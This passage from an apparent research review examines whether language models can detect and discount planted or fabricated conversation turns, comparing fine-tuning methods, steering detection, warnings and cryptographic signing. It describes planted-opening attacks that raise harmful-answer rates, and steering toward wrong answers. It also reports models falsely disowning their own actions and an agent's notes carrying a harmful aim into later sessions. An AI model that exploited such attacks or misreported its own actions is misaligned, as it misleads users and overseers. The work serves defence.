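They compared three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate its own correct responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to prefer a correct response over an incorrect one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, it wrote four responses at a time and a classifier scored each one. All three methods trained only the response to the follow-up question. The researchers trained on requests from three benchmarks and tested on 584 from a fourth.

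The table covers the six larger models. The last column shows how much more often planted openings led to harmful answers after training, as a range across the three methods. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Gap before | Supervised | GRPO | DPO | Change in attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.7 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 | −6.3 to −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 | 29.1 | 49.5 | 57.0 | +13.4 to +14.0 |
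| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7 | 18.3 | 25.3 | 46.2 | +7.9 to +9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.9 | 63.0 | 70.5 | 66.6 | +3.1 to +5.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.6 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 27.6 | +26.9 to +28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.6 to +1.3 |

The gap grew in all six models with every method. The researchers say this happened mainly because models claimed more of their own answers. That is clearly right for Llama-3.1-8B, which claimed 79.5% of its own answers after supervised training, up from 39.9%, while its claims of planted answers fell only slightly, from 19.2% to 16.4%. It is less true of Gemma-3-27B, whose claims of planted answers fell from 42.0% to 23.5% with DPO, a larger change than the one for its own answers.

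### What the models learned to report

A model could widen the gap by judging whether an answer is harmful, without learning anything about who wrote it. When Llama-3.1-8B after DPO answers harmful requests freely, it mostly refuses, and only 5.5% of its answers are harmful. After a planted opening, 53.1% are. If the model said it wrote every safe answer and denied writing every harmful one, the gap would be the difference between those rates, or 47.6 points. The measured gap is 67.0 points, so harmfulness could explain much of the result but probably not all of it.

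A test on the untrained models supports the same conclusion. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a harmless opening unrelated to the request, the gap for the Qwen models was within a point of zero. Two Gemma models did at least as well with these openings as with harmful ones, so Gemma may be using a cue more closely related to authorship.

The training also failed to carry over to another question, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Llama-3.1-8B's gap on this question fell from 12.7 points to between zero and 5.3, and Gemma-3-12B's fell from 21.2 to between 13.2 and 16.4. The larger Qwen models almost always denied tampering, before and after training. If the training had made the models better at identifying who wrote the text, we would expect some improvement on both questions.

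Attack success rose on most models, as the researchers say, but by very different amounts. When they scored the answers with a larger judge model, attack success rose in every case except Qwen3-32B with GRPO, where it fell 0.9 points. Their explanation is that a model reads planted text and continues it with the same weights, so a change that helps with the follow-up question can also affect the continuation.

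Better self-report is a plausible cause of the rise in attack success, but the cause may instead be something the three methods share, such as the harmful transcripts they all used. On most models, the methods raised attack success by nearly the same amount, despite very different effects on the recognition gap. Training on the same transcripts with an unrelated follow-up question would help distinguish between these explanations.

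### Detecting changes to activations

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect a different kind of interference, *activation steering*, in which researchers add a vector representing a concept, such as London, to a model's activations. Lindsey's concept injection is one example. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open-weight models on 500 concepts, along with random vectors, misleading prompts and cases with nothing added, then tested them on 121 new concepts.

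Training raised Qwen2.5-32B's detection rate for added vectors from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the model named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the models reported a vector when the researchers had added none. Training worked much less well on Llama 3 8B, which reached 43.3%.

Yet the trained models were easier to steer. In a test on five of them, vectors that pushed toward a particular wrong answer had success rates 4.3 to 25.4 points higher than before training. Part of this increase occurred because strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent replies didn't contain the wrong answer the researchers were looking for.

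The training also damaged safety in general. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. General damage explains less of the result for planted text, because the models trained by Nguyen and colleagues changed by no more than about 6 points when they answered harmful requests freely.

It is tempting to read the 95.5% as a sign that models could learn to spot planted text equally well. But a steering vector leaves a much more convenient trace. Fonseca Rivera and Africa model its detectability as a signal-to-noise ratio:

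SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the added vector, α is its strength, and Σ describes how the activations normally vary. A vector stands out if it is strong or points in a direction in which the activations normally vary little. The trained detector depended heavily on direction. Among vectors of equal size, Gemma 2 9B caught 64–96% of those that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors and 0–9% of the rest.

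Planted text adds no vector, so all a model can detect is a mismatch with what it would have written.

Experiments on Gemma-3-27B suggest that detecting injected concepts and recognizing planted text also rely on different mechanisms. Researchers can remove a model's *refusal direction*, the direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that this raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. When Nguyen and colleagues made the same kind of edit to the same model, its recognition gap for planted text shrank from 13.1 points to 2.4, but removing random directions didn't shrink the gap.

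The effect of training differs too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, general DPO training gave a model some ability to detect injected concepts, but supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies did not. For planted text, supervised fine-tuning helped at least a little in all the larger models, though in that case the researchers trained directly on the answers they wanted.

### Warning the model

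A warning comes closer to discounting than any of this training does. Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 in a system prompt that someone might have inserted some of the assistant's text. They told the model to continue as normal if the text sounded like its own, and to refuse only to be steered by text that wasn't its own.

On the everyday preference questions, the warning raised resistance to planted text by 17 to 45 points, depending on where the text appeared, and raised detection by 24 to 28 points. But when the earlier turn was genuine, the warning also raised the rate at which Opus 4.5 dropped its own answer, from 1% to 12%.

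Whether that is a good trade depends on how common planted text is. Let p be the share of conversations that contain it, b the gain in resistance, c the rise in false alarms, and v the value of one correct reversal relative to the cost of one mistaken reversal. The warning is worthwhile if

p > c / (c + b·v)

With c at 0.11, v at 1 and b between 0.17 and 0.45, planted text would have to appear in at least 20–39% of conversations, depending on b, for the warning to do more good than harm. If a correct reversal is worth 100 times as much (v = 100), the threshold falls to 0.2–0.6%. These are rough figures from one model and trivial questions, but they suggest that such a warning suits a service under attack better than ordinary chat.

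The experiments also suggest why a model that reports planted text more often may not discount it more. When another model had rephrased the planted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it were 4.7 times as high, but the odds that it resisted were only 1.6 times as high. When the text argued against the model's usual preference, the odds of detection were 1.7 times as high and the odds of resistance were 32 times as high. A model that learns to recognize a style that isn't its own would probably report more planted text but follow it about as often as before.

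### The cost of disowning genuine turns

A model that changes its mind about indie games does no harm, but an agent's earlier turns may record a promise, a mistake or a deleted file. If the agent disowns a deletion it did carry out, the user may search for an intruder who doesn't exist. This is a realistic risk, because Opus 4.6 already disowns most of its own successful coding work when asked.

An agent that distrusts a true record also does its job worse. In the AppWorld tests by Pakhomov and colleagues, after a false report that a change had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 often made the change again. An agent that wrongly dismissed its own record of success might do the same.

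Suppose a shop's developer writes a message in which the shop's assistant appears to promise a customer a refund. The model would be correct to say that it didn't write the message, but that is hardly a reason for the shop to ignore a promise the customer has seen.

Disowning its own text might help a model only when that text contains a mistake. Tsui found that models often corrected an error in the user's message but not the same error in their own reply. A model that attributed its own mistake to someone else might correct it more readily, but it would be wrong about where the mistake came from.

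Training can raise or lower the rate at which a model falsely disowns answers it wrote freely, and developers who check only planted answers will miss the change. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from about 60% before training to 21–29% afterward, while GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 79% to 92%.

Recovery training mostly avoids this problem because it depends on what the text says, so a model can stop a harmful reply without working out who began it. For safety, it therefore seems to me a better approach than training models to discount words they didn't write, which I would keep for questions where authorship matters, such as what an agent actually did.

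### Training on true and false authorship

The most direct approach would train a model on earlier turns that it did and didn't write, and reward it for relying more on its own. There is a limit to what such training can achieve, because identical transcripts always produce identical predictions. The recognition gap for a given conversation can't exceed

½ · Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

where a ranges over the possible earlier replies, P(a) is the probability that the model would have written a reply, and Q(a) is the probability that the other author would have. Suppose the model picks indie games 90% of the time and blockbusters 10%, in fixed wording. If the other author always picks blockbusters, the largest possible gap is 90 points. If the other author imitates the model's choices perfectly, it is zero.

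Early work on authorship recognition used standalone texts instead of chat turns. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick their own summary of an article from a pair. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that the base version of Llama 3 could barely tell model output from human writing, and suggested that a model needs exposure to its own text before it can recognize it.

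The same work identified a vector for self-recognition. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) explains that researchers can use this vector to make the model claim or disclaim a text. The 2024 paper describes the vector as promising for resisting jailbreaks, but using it to make a model disclaim text doesn't make the model's disclaimers more accurate.

Of these studies, the one by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to the direct approach, because its training labels reflect who actually wrote each answer in a chat. However, its planted answers differ from the ones the model wrote freely in content as well as authorship, and the training rewards only what the model says about the answers. None of these studies trains a model to rely on its own earlier turns and discount equally good planted ones, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a study.

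Training a model to discount words it did not write will require planted and genuine turns that match in topic, quality and harmfulness, with no stray formatting. When Opus 4.5 detected planted reasoning in the preference tests, it cited an odd structure in 97% of cases, usually the visible tag around the reasoning. A model trained on that material might learn to look for the tag. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured lower entropy on a model's own text, which might be a better signal, though the effect was missing in the smallest models.

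### Verifying the history outside the model

Software can record who wrote each part of a conversation, which the model can't reconstruct from the text. Anthropic's newer models already reject prefills, but not fabricated turns. A provider could prevent fabricated turns by requiring conversations to be stored on its own servers and ignoring any other version.

Russinovich and Salem proposed signing, which would let developers keep the history themselves. The provider would use a secret key to compute a short code from each reply and send the code with the reply. When the developer sent the reply back, the provider would compute the code again, and a single changed word would produce a mismatch. The code would also have to cover the conversation before the reply. Otherwise, an attacker could move a genuine reply to a place where the model would never have written it.

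*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), which deals with the origin of text in general, describes cryptographic records as a shift from detection to verification, but notes that few platforms use them and that their coverage has gaps.

Strict checks would interfere with legitimate work. Developers write example turns, shorten long conversations and switch between models, all of which would break the chain of signatures. Safety evaluators would need special permission to insert a fabricated history. A provider could instead accept unsigned turns and put them under a separate role marker. The model would then have information about authorship, but it would still need training to use it, because a message's style can influence the model more than its marker does.

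A valid signature also shows only where a reply came from. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, notes that an agent had written itself carried a harmful aim into later sessions and would have passed any signature check.

Software checks don't protect open-weight models, because whoever runs the model also controls the checks. Only the protection from training is built into the weights, but it is weak. The version of Llama-2 that Qi and colleagues trained to recover was still vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful examples.
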